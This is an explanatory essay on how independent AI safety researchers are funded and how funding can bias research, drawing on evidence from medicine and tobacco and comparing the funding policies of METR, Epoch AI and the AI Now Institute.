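# How funders and independent AI safety researchers should govern their relationship

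## Who pays for independent AI safety research

Independent AI safety researchers study the risks of advanced AI systems from outside the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are called developers. A researcher counts as independent if no developer employs or owns them, which is a fairly weak standard because it doesn't restrict who funds them. Most of these researchers don't charge for their findings, so they depend largely on foundations, governments and rich individuals who expect no financial return. But some of their funding comes from developers, or from people who became rich from a developer's shares, and most of the problems start with this funding.

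### The work

Independent researchers do roughly four kinds of work. Evaluators assess a named developer's models or safety practices. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it also investigates incidents. Technical researchers look for methods that apply to any developer's models, such as ways to detect and contain an agent that does something no human intended.

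Policy researchers ask what governments and companies should do about the risks. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that gathers data on AI progress and builds tests for models, does not go quite that far. Its *Funders* explains that staff might estimate how many developers a proposed rule would cover, but they don't recommend rules. The list also includes journalists, because philanthropy pays for some of them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that the outlet's primary funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the grantmakers the article is about.

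Independence matters for all of them and most for evaluators. An evaluation is harder to check than a policy paper, whose reasoning is on the page, or a technical experiment, which other researchers can often repeat. The developer controls access to the model, so few outsiders can run the test again. The result may also affect one company's product launch, its dealings with regulators and its share price. Anthropic acknowledges the need for independence in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. According to Transformer, the February 2026 version recommends that major developers commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic.

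### The funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of the specialist grantmakers. It is often confused with Good Ventures, a separate foundation that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. Open Philanthropy began as that foundation's giving vehicle. When it changed its name, it introduced funds for separate causes, including AI safety, that other donors can join. Coefficient looks for donors who can give more than $250,000 a year and now describes itself as an adviser as well as a funder. Moskovitz is still its biggest source of money, as Transformer notes, and the $300 million that Coefficient says it raised from others went to global health and wellbeing. Its AI safety grants therefore probably still come mostly from his Facebook fortune.

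That fortune is also linked to Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested early. The couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally, according to a spokesperson cited in a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The transfer addresses private gain, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares and spends the proceeds on grants, the grants will still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. A researcher whose funding depends on a developer's finances through a funder's shares has what is called indirect exposure, even if they have never met anyone from the developer.

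The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller body, recommends recipients to donors. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy people on their giving and runs pooled funds, which combine several donors' money so that nobody can trace a grant to a single donor. METR has received support through both organizations.

Governments pay too, as donors or customers. The UK's AI Security Institute is among METR's donors, while the European AI Office pays METR under contract for technical advice on assessing loss-of-control risks. Developers mostly pay as customers. Epoch AI lists evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and work for OpenAI on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

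Employees of AI developers are the newest group of funders, and potentially a very large one. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and led the February revision of its policy. He has written, in a remark reported by Transformer, that many of his colleagues socialize in the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company. A reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic could therefore still be funded largely from its employees' salaries and stock. METR already turns down donations from frontier developers' staff.

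Epoch AI's accounts of its own funding are unusually precise, itemising donations of $70,000 and above. Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, about fifty times the $451,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in the same month. Coefficient's listed donations since June 2022 total $47.8 million, roughly 96% of all the donations with a figure attached. Its share of Epoch's total income must be somewhat lower, because the list omits small donors and gives no amounts for one foundation or for the contracts. Other organisations will have a different mix of funders. METR names more than a dozen donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED.

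### Gifts, grants and contracts

Funders give money on different terms. A gift is money given without asking for any particular work. A grant is money for a stated charitable purpose, and the recipient usually applies for it and reports on it afterwards. The recipient can spend an unrestricted grant on any part of its mission, while a restricted grant is for a named project. Coefficient's $22.7 million to Epoch AI was unrestricted general support, while its $2.74 million in March 2026 was for a public tracker of data centres.

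Under a paid contract, the customer buys something specific, can refuse to pay for work that never arrives, and may have rights over the result. A donor who dislikes a finding generally has no such claim and can only decline to give again, though that may be a serious threat if the donor supplies most of the budget. Epoch AI tries to charge at least what industry consultants charge, so that its donors do not subsidise its customers. In practice, grants and contracts can be hard to distinguish, because a grant for one narrow project with a list of deliverables is similar to a purchase.

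Epoch received several gifts through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities. The donor gives up the money and takes the tax deduction immediately, then recommends recipients later, perhaps much later.

Some support is in kind, meaning anything of value other than money, such as computing credits, office space, staff time or access to a model. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill the use of their models, so free tokens are free use. A developer's tokens can be used only on that developer's models. By contrast, the $600,000 that Coefficient gave Epoch AI in July 2026 as a compute budget was cash, so Epoch could in principle choose among providers.

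### Four kinds of independence

When an organisation calls itself independent it may mean any of several things, and they come apart easily.

Researchers have financial independence if nobody with a stake in their findings gives them money they would miss. They have operational independence if they can choose the question, pick the staff and run the study without needing the consent of the party they are studying. They have editorial independence if they alone decide what is published, when, and in what words. They have perceived independence if a reasonable outsider who knew the arrangements would trust the result.

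METR has no money from AI developers, but it isn't fully independent of them, because it needs their models to do its job and a developer could make that job harder by withdrawing access. An evaluator who works inside a developer's offices needs even more of its cooperation. Epoch AI, by contrast, takes developers' fees and invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks. It says that before accepting a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything publishable. An outsider would want to see the same promise in the contracts.

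People may doubt a funder's independence whether or not the doubt is justified. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", as quoted in Transformer. This is an allegation, and funders refuse grants for many reasons. Still, suspicion was inevitable because Coefficient's main backer was an early investor in Anthropic and one of Coefficient's founders works there.

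### The new money from Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). It had priced them at $83 each, raising $81 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) had announced that 5% of the company's shares would go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. About half the staff pledge shares through a scheme in which the company adds more, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic estimates that these commitments together amount to about a fifth of the company.

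The table's estimates for employees and for the company's match come from TechCrunch, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The value of the fund is 5% of $1.5 trillion.

| Source of the money | Size | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion | Pledged |
| Co-founders | 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the listing price | Pledged |
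| Employees | About $23 billion | Pledged; most shares still locked up |
| Company match | Over 550 million shares, about $53 billion | Reserved, to follow employees' gifts |
| Research and action on AI's effects on workers | $200 million | Committed by the company, separately from the fund |
| City of San Francisco | $50 million | Donated by the company, separately from the fund |

The only completed gift in the table is the last, and it has nothing to do with AI safety. The $156 billion in UA.News' headline is the sum of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match at a share price of about $95, and it leaves out the co-founders. All these values change with the share price. In October, investors were anticipating a valuation of $2 trillion, at which the same 5% would have been worth $100 billion.

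Sources disagree on whether the fund has received its 5% stake, so it is safer to count it as a pledge until there is better evidence of a transfer. UA.News writes that the fund "received" the shares, but Anthropic's announcement made the commitment subject to stockholder approval, and the Associated Press still described it as a plan after the listing. The stake may also grow, because the board can add 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. The board could next do so at a share price of about $124.50.

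The fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so a researcher who accepts a grant from it and might one day evaluate Anthropic would be taking money from Anthropic itself. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving and has promised to report on what the fund does. But unlike a foundation, a limited liability company need not pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, points out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that this leaves decisions with the company and makes openness voluntary.

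Employees' money is further from the company's control, and it will come slowly. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press report on WFTV. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most have to use a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days, twice the legal minimum.

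The wider body of shareholders can sell on a similar schedule. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* took the schedule from a prospectus that predates the final pricing. Up to 1.6 billion shares, none of them the founders', could become available for sale in the first 76 days. A release of up to 3 billion follows the first-quarter results or the 180th day, whichever is earlier, and so comes by mid-May 2027 at the latest. In February, before the listing, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, although buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers.

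Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion across all its causes since 2014. The Anthropic co-founders' pledge alone is about fourteen times that. OpenAI also has a fortune marked for charity. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

Nobody has published how much of this money will go to independent safety researchers, so it could be very little or a great deal. Anthropic counts safety research as part of its in-house work, and it has suggested using the fund for large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and bolder efforts on AI's disruption of work. Its employees seem more likely to fund independent researchers. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggested that employees' money would tend to go to AI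 safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most measurable good. Some of the shares will first go into donor-advised funds, where they will count as given to charity before any researcher receives money.

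## How funding shapes research without anyone giving orders

A funder can change what a field concludes without asking any researcher to change a result. In the workshop record *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (National Academies, 2023), Lisa Bero of the University of Colorado describes a "cycle of bias" in which a sponsor can influence the research question, the methods, the conduct of the study and the decision to publish. The choice of whom to fund and researchers' guesses about what a funder would dislike can also shape research. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, tobacco and food, where companies have sponsored research for decades and others have had time to tally the results.

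### Choosing the question

A company can pay for sound research on subjects that are unlikely to hurt it. Five tobacco companies funded such research through the Center for Indoor Air Research. Bero told the workshop that none of the center's peer-reviewed projects dealt with secondhand smoke. They covered subjects such as carpet fumes and whether an office plant improves the air. The center also funded work on secondhand smoke, but that work was not peer-reviewed and was used in court cases rather than published in journals. *The Science for Profit Model*, an account of how corporations influence science, points out that research can be methodologically sound and still be certain to give "safe" results because of its subject.

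The broadest evidence on this route is a scoping review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, who searched every field and found 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas. The review maps those studies without pooling them into one estimate. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises the findings. Nineteen studies compared topics by sponsor and showed that companies favoured questions about things they could sell. Seven drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which describe deliberate plans to set agendas that would support the companies' policy positions and protect them from lawsuits. The other ten asked researchers about their experience. Those who took industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses, and researchers' views of industry's proper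 role tended to match whether they accepted its money.

The review gives no figure for how far agendas moved. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that some scholars have found no significant skew in academic agendas, and that both they and the scholars who did find one relied on interviews, surveys and case studies. Interviews and surveys may miss influences that researchers did not notice.

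This kind of influence shows up as a lopsided list of topics. When Fabbri's group examined research funded by food companies, only Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre had published enough detail to analyse. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that about 40% of the projects concerned physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food. Anyone could run the same check on an AI developer's grants, but only if the developer publishes a list of them. They could, for instance, compare how many grants concern users who misuse models with how many concern how the company trains its models.

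### Choosing the grantee

A sponsor can also leave the question and methods to researchers, but fund those whose methods tend to give the results it likes. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) shows how this can bias a whole research community without corrupting anyone in it. This is a selection effect, in which a field's findings shift because of who gets funded.

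Their case is a group of heart drugs. In the 1970s cardiologists came to believe that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make the irregularity worse. His group reserved them for high-risk patients and judged them by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth and another researcher, Winkle, judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular. Measuring that takes days or weeks instead of years and costs far less.

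Drug companies funded the researchers who measured heartbeats. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate heart-rhythm drugs. Holman and Bruner stress that he held the same views before the companies paid him as afterwards. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Over the 1980s, heartbeat measurement became the default, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs increased deaths. Many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in that trial. Estimates of the number of deaths the drugs caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

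Suppose a hundred researchers test AI models for harmful behaviour, and each publishes one paper. Fifty give the models long simulated jobs and find harm in 60% of their studies. The other fifty use short questionnaires and find harm in 20%. A sponsor then pays for the questionnaire researchers to publish three papers each.

| | Papers | Papers reporting harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jobs, before and after | 50 | 30 | 60% |
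| Questionnaires, before | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Questionnaires, after | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Whole field, before | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Whole field, after | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The share of papers reporting harm falls from 40% to 30%, though nobody changed a finding. The number of such papers rises from 40 to 60, so the sponsor could truthfully say it had paid for more evidence of harm. A reader who sorted the papers by method would still see rates of 60% and 20%, but a policymaker who asked what most studies find would be more reassured than before.

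The example does not show which method is right. If long simulated jobs exaggerate the danger, the sponsor has made the literature more accurate. Selection does harm when the sponsor prefers a method for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

The effect of funding also compounds. Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which twenty researchers choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. Each researcher measures success slightly differently, in a way that favors one treatment or the other. A company funds anyone whose method favors the worse treatment by more than a set margin, which lets them run more trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies a colleague's method, with the chance of copying each colleague equal to that colleague's share of the field's output.

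In the invented example, a newcomer originally had an even chance of learning to use questionnaires. After the sponsor's intervention, the chance is 75%, because 150 of the 200 papers use them. If the field came to consist of 75 sponsored questionnaire researchers and 25 researchers who used simulated jobs, only 24% of papers would report harm.

The simulated researchers weighed evidence rationally, and the simulation was designed so that money could not affect their beliefs. Even so, the more the company spent, the less often they settled on the better treatment. The effect disappeared when all the researchers measured success the same way, because the company then had nobody to favour.

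Holman and Bruner also tested the obvious remedy, an independent public funder. This funder made matters worse when it rewarded the most productive researchers, because the company's money had made the researchers it favoured more productive. It helped significantly when it ignored company-funded work when awarding grants. The simulations show that the mechanism can work but not how often it does, partly because the simulated researchers, unlike real ones, never argue about whose method is better.

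*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), another modelling paper, describes how selection and publicity reinforce each other. Selection produces more favourable results, and a company can then pass those on to policymakers and leave out the rest.

These effects can't be seen in any single paper. An outsider would have to look across the whole field for a few well-funded people who use the same method, train most of the newcomers and sit on the panels. The usual safeguards, such as freedom to publish and protection for whistle-blowers, do not help here, and in the heart drug case nobody had any wrongdoing to report.

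### Shaping the design

An honest study can still address a question that suits its sponsor. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can show that a drug works, but not whether a rival's drug works better. Sponsors often have the chance to influence these choices. Of 200 industry-funded drug trials that Bero discussed at the workshop, the sponsor helped design 92% and helped analyze the data from 73%.

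*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from social media. Researchers testing whether crowd-sourced fact-checks on Twitter, now X, reduce the spread of false posts measured sharing only after a fact-check had appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the checks looked more useful than they were. Meta's researchers accepted weaker statistical evidence than usual (a threshold of p < 0.1) when reporting benefits to users' well-being, while Meta's 2020 election studies applied stricter corrections to possible harms. Experiments that ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks may also miss harms that build up over years.

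AI evaluations involve similar choices. An evaluator who gives a model ten minutes for a task will probably find fewer dangerous abilities than one who gives it a day and better tools. A specialist can find these choices in the methods section if it is complete. They are easier to find if the evaluator published a plan beforehand, because readers can then see any change from it.

### Suppression and delay

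Sponsors who control the data or have a right to approve publication can withhold results. Bero gives the example of gabapentin, whose maker sponsored 19 trials of the drug for nerve pain. Seven were never published. Some of the published papers replaced the planned main outcome with a different one that was statistically significant. Bero and her colleagues could establish this because they had internal company documents to compare with the papers. Sponsors can do similar damage by delaying publication. Her work suggests that manufacturers of perfluorinated chemicals, which persist in the environment for a long time, were late to publish what they knew about the health effects.

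When funding influences which studies are published, the evidence is a gap between the studies people began and the ones they published. Public trial registries make this gap easier to find in medicine. Journals that publish technology research do not usually require registration, so evidence in that field tends to come from leaks. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they allege show the company hiding research on risks to children in its virtual reality products. Meta has replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

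An independent AI safety researcher is harder to silence than an employee, who normally needs permission to publish. A developer would need a veto in the contract, or control of data the researcher needs to publish, to block publication.

### Guessing what the funder wants

Researchers may also censor themselves without being asked. They might drop a proposal, soften a conclusion or leave a company's name out of the abstract. Winkle's cancelled contracts could make other cardiologists more cautious, whether or not the companies intended that.

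*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites psychological research showing that people of integrity feel a pull to return even small favours. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) warns of a "chilling effect" from companies' power over individual careers, and proposes that companies fund institutions rather than named people. It bases this warning on how careers work and doesn't measure the effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers who depend on a platform's data might hesitate to publish findings that could lose them access. They report that X told some researchers to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month.

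Self-censorship leaves almost no trace, since the papers it prevents are never written. Researchers may not recognise it in themselves, or may not admit to it in surveys. Both claims that it is widespread in AI safety and assurances that it does not happen are therefore hard to verify.

### What the sponsorship studies measured

The best-known measurement is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if half of the other studies favoured a drug, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as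 likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers covered harmful side effects, and the interval for those, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

The National Academies' account of Bero's talk puts the gap in results at "about 30 times", presumably a slip for 30%.

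Poor technique does not explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how the two sets of studies randomised patients or followed them up, and sponsored studies more often properly concealed who was getting which treatment. But the conclusions of sponsored studies were only 0.83 times as likely to match their results as those of other studies. The reviewers inferred that industry bias exists and that standard quality checklists miss it, as one would expect if the bias comes from the choice of comparison or researcher.

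Studies of tobacco and food found larger differences, usually in smaller samples. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined reviews published from 1980 to 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that Barnes and Bero found 106 reviews, and that reviewers with tobacco ties were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking is harmless. Bero later said that she and Barnes had also looked at topic, year and peer review, and that only sponsorship was associated with the conclusion. The 88 is probably an odds ratio. If it were a ratio of probabilities, at most about 1% of the reviewers without tobacco ties could have called passive smoking harmless.

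*Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020) gives revised figures for an earlier comparison of reviews of diet drinks. Reviewers with a financial conflict of interest reached favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 reviews, and reviewers without one did so in 1 of 9. The first rate is 7.36 times the second, but the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 47.22, so the true difference could be slight or very large. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) summarises a study of 206 papers on milk, soft drinks and juice, including 35 experiments on the drinks' effects. None of the 16 experiments funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19.

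These findings are all correlations, so they cannot show whether funding changed the results or funders chose researchers who would have reached the same results anyway. In the invented example above, 80% of sponsored papers report no harm, compared with 40% of the rest. That ratio of 2 is well above Cochrane's 1.27, even though nobody in the example did anything wrong. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the difference would reflect better drugs. The other studies are not a neutral baseline either, because governments and charities have preferences too. Isolating the effect of money requires assigning the payer at random, as a trial with pollution auditors did.

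The method also needs a comparison group. Bero notes that it fails when a drug's manufacturers have sponsored every study of it. A small field that gets most of its money from one foundation has much the same problem.

### Technology and AI research

The 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues argues from cases, mostly about social media, and discusses AI in passing. The same four authors then measured industry ties in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). They checked 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their staff. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, while only 20% mentioned one. Articles on why people share misinformation had more ties than average, and articles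 on the dynamics of the platforms themselves had fewer.

This fits the worry that companies prefer research that blames users, but the study says it cannot tell whether the money changed what researchers studied or went to people who already had those interests. An article counts as having a tie if even one co-author has one, so the 49% looks high. On the other hand, public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding that editors listed on their own CVs, so the count must have missed many ties.

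In a larger study of AI citations, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged industry funding grew from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers passed the study's threshold for highly cited papers, compared with 4% of papers with public or charitable funding and 2% of those with no funding. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

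More citations could reflect better equipment, more famous authors or better work. They could also reflect selection, as in the simulation, where funding increases output, which increases influence. The study does not measure whether findings favoured the funder. It also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the biggest AI conferences, because the database did not cover it, and ends before most current AI safety organisations had published much.

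The comparison with tobacco goes back to a 2020 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recounts it. The Abdallas asked readers to imagine a huge health policy conference in 2019 where tobacco companies paid for much of the event and many of the speakers, as an analogy for NeurIPS. They also reported that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or an award from one.

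The comparison shows well how normal such money had become, but it is a weaker guide to what the money does. Court cases forced tobacco companies to release documents showing their intentions, and nobody has a comparable archive for AI developers. Much of the industry's money in computer science goes to building things, such as better image recognition, and has little to do with whether a product harms people. Industry ties may also bring benefits that tobacco money never did. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) raises concerns about the industry's reach but cites a 2005 finding that industry-funded academics publish more and can take on more novel topics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves oppose a complete separation, because collaboration gives researchers data they could not otherwise get.

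None of these studies measures funding bias in AI safety research. One reason may be that it is unusually hard to tell which result a sponsor would want. A drug company wants its drug to work, whereas an AI developer usually wants a reassuring evaluation before a launch but can also benefit from an alarming one, which can advertise how powerful the model is or support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A fair test would need several teams with different funders to evaluate the same models, with agreement in advance on what counts as a favourable result. Until then, the case for worrying about funding bias in AI safety research rests on analogy with other fields and on mechanisms that have operated there. That is enough reason to take precautions, but not to dismiss a particular finding because of who paid for it.

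### Foundations

A foundation with nothing to sell can also narrow a field. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the funder backs people whose methods meet its test, whatever its reason for the test, and nothing depends on profit. A foundation whose staff are convinced that the main danger is losing control of AI agents would probably fund that question before AI-assisted fraud or the effects on jobs, and back researchers who share their outlook. Its call for proposals might name the methods the staff find persuasive. The researchers it backed would publish more and train most of the newcomers, and after ten years the literature might look like a consensus, even though everyone had been sincere.

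The terms of a foundation's grant affect how it can influence research. Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, but the largest gift was unrestricted, so Epoch can choose its own questions and methods. The foundation still chooses whom to fund, and that choice may matter more when the grant is unrestricted. Foundations seem less likely than developers to suppress findings, because they seldom control the data, but a foundation that has staked its reputation on a programme may be reluctant to publicise its failure. Whether grantees hold back public criticism to please foundations is a separate dispute.

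Foundations have a good defence against some of this criticism. They can't fund everyone, and their job is to prefer the methods they think are better. If nobody else would pay, there may be hardly any field without their lopsided funding. Variety also has a drawback, since even with no company money in the simulation, researchers were less likely to settle on the better treatment the more their methods differed.

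A grantee who needs a foundation's next grant has a financial interest in sharing the foundation's outlook, or in appearing to. Bero is sceptical of the growing attention to non-financial interests. She argues that the evidence for bias from money is extensive, and that companies like to divert attention from it by raising matters such as whether a nutrition researcher is a vegetarian. Her criticism is fair when applied to researchers' private beliefs, but a foundation's outlook influences its grantees through money.

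The simulation's result about independent funders applies to foundations. A group that gets free computing from a developer can run more experiments than one that doesn't, and will probably publish more. If a foundation then favors applicants with more papers, it will tend to fund the groups the developer already chose. To avoid that, its staff would have to ask applicants which of their papers relied on a developer's support, and judge each applicant on the other papers.

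## Deciding which money to accept

Research organisations cannot stop funders from favouring the people and methods they like, but they can decide whose money to accept. Their policies differ mainly in how far back they trace a donation. A policy that bans donations from a company may still allow them from its employees, and one that bans both may still allow them from a foundation whose wealth consists of the company's shares.

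### Four policies, from strictest to loosest

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier developers' employees. The phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts through donor-advised funds, where the charity that runs the account legally makes the donation on the employee's advice. METR has assessed risks at most of the leading developers, so nearly any developer's money would come from a company it may have to criticise. A complete ban is also easier to check than a limit, because a single payment would prove a breach, while checking a limit of 10% of income requires seeing the accounts. The ban doesn't cover free tokens. It also can't stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, a practice that worries some experts, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

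The AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy and the power of AI companies, accepts no corporate donations. This rule excludes more companies than METR's, since it also covers businesses such as banks and electricity suppliers. A broader rule suits policy researchers because a single law may affect several industries. A limit on data centres, for example, would matter to electricity suppliers as well as AI developers. But the rule also turns away companies with no stake in the organisation's findings. An organisation that bans corporate donors should also state in writing whether companies may be paying customers and whether their staff may give as individuals.

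Under a third policy, researchers take a developer's money for some work but never for assessing that developer. A team might accept a grant from Google DeepMind to improve the monitoring of AI agents but decline to evaluate its models. Developers can offer money and technical knowledge that few foundations have, and other researchers can test a monitoring method for themselves.

It is hard to define what counts as assessing the payer. A team that takes money from one developer and evaluates a rival could please its payer with a harsh report. A team that builds a benchmark affects how good the payer's models look, even if somebody else runs the test. And a developer that supplies 30% of a team's budget, even for unrelated work, can withdraw the money over anything the team publishes. A sound version of the policy would therefore cover the payer's rivals and any benchmarks on which the payer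 competes, and would cap developers' share of the budget. That would leave an evaluator almost no developer money to take, so the policy mostly suits technical researchers.

Epoch AI has the loosest policy of the four. It works for developers, sometimes evaluating their models, and publishes a list of its funders and clients. It developed the FrontierMath benchmark with OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 it audited FrontierMath's data with OpenAI and tested a system called the AI co-mathematician on the benchmark for Google DeepMind. One client had therefore helped make the benchmark that Epoch used to test another client's system. The list also includes xAI, Anthropic, the investment firm Bridgewater and the EU's AI Office.

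Epoch argues that partners who make important decisions about AI give it useful feedback on what to study, and that any profit from contracts subsidises its public research. Before taking on a partner, it asks whether the work will be public and whether Epoch will learn anything from it. It has promised to disclose any sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry, which lets readers discount a finding if they distrust the client. But its list of contracts gives years and subjects without prices, and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can therefore tell that OpenAI is a client, but not whether Epoch could afford to lose its business.

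According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better.

### What refusal costs

METR described the downside of its policy in an appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum. Developers' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of the models' training, so METR needs staff who understand the latest research. Those people could instead work for developers, where pay has been rising very fast. METR said that hiring was the main limit on how much research it could publish, and that fundraising limited hiring to some degree.

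If an evaluator can't afford to hire people who understand a developer's argument, it may approve a bad one, and nobody outside will know. This is a reason to take more money from more sources, but a weaker reason to take it from developers, because the evaluator would then depend on the companies whose salaries made those people too expensive to hire.

METR has nevertheless grown without their money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months (Infobae, *Quién está detrás de METR*, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, attributes a run of hiring to donors and strong interest from candidates. The hires included researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. METR would be expected to thank donors in a report written for them, but the hires are a matter of fact.

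Some organisations may not be able to follow METR's policy. METR is probably the best-known organisation of its kind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly named it as a suitable evaluator. A team of four people with no track record might have to choose between accepting a developer's grant and closing.

Anthropic's listing also increased how much money evaluators give up by refusing donations from its employees. If employees gave 1% of their estimated $23 billion in pledges to evaluators, the evaluators would receive $230 million, more than three times what METR raised in its record half-year. METR has ruled out accepting its share of that money.

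### Donations from developers' employees

In the same appeal, METR said it was still open to donations from individual employees of developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It listed this among its conflicting incentives. METR's *Why donate?* now repeats the complete ban.

Anthropic's rules for its own reviewers are less clear on the point. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, sets rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. Anthropic may not choose a reviewing organisation that has a financial interest in the company. The people who do the review and everyone above them in their organisation may not have such an interest either, nor may they be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers should also have reasons to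 be candid, which rules out any team that depends "entirely" on work with Anthropic and similar companies for its income and standing.

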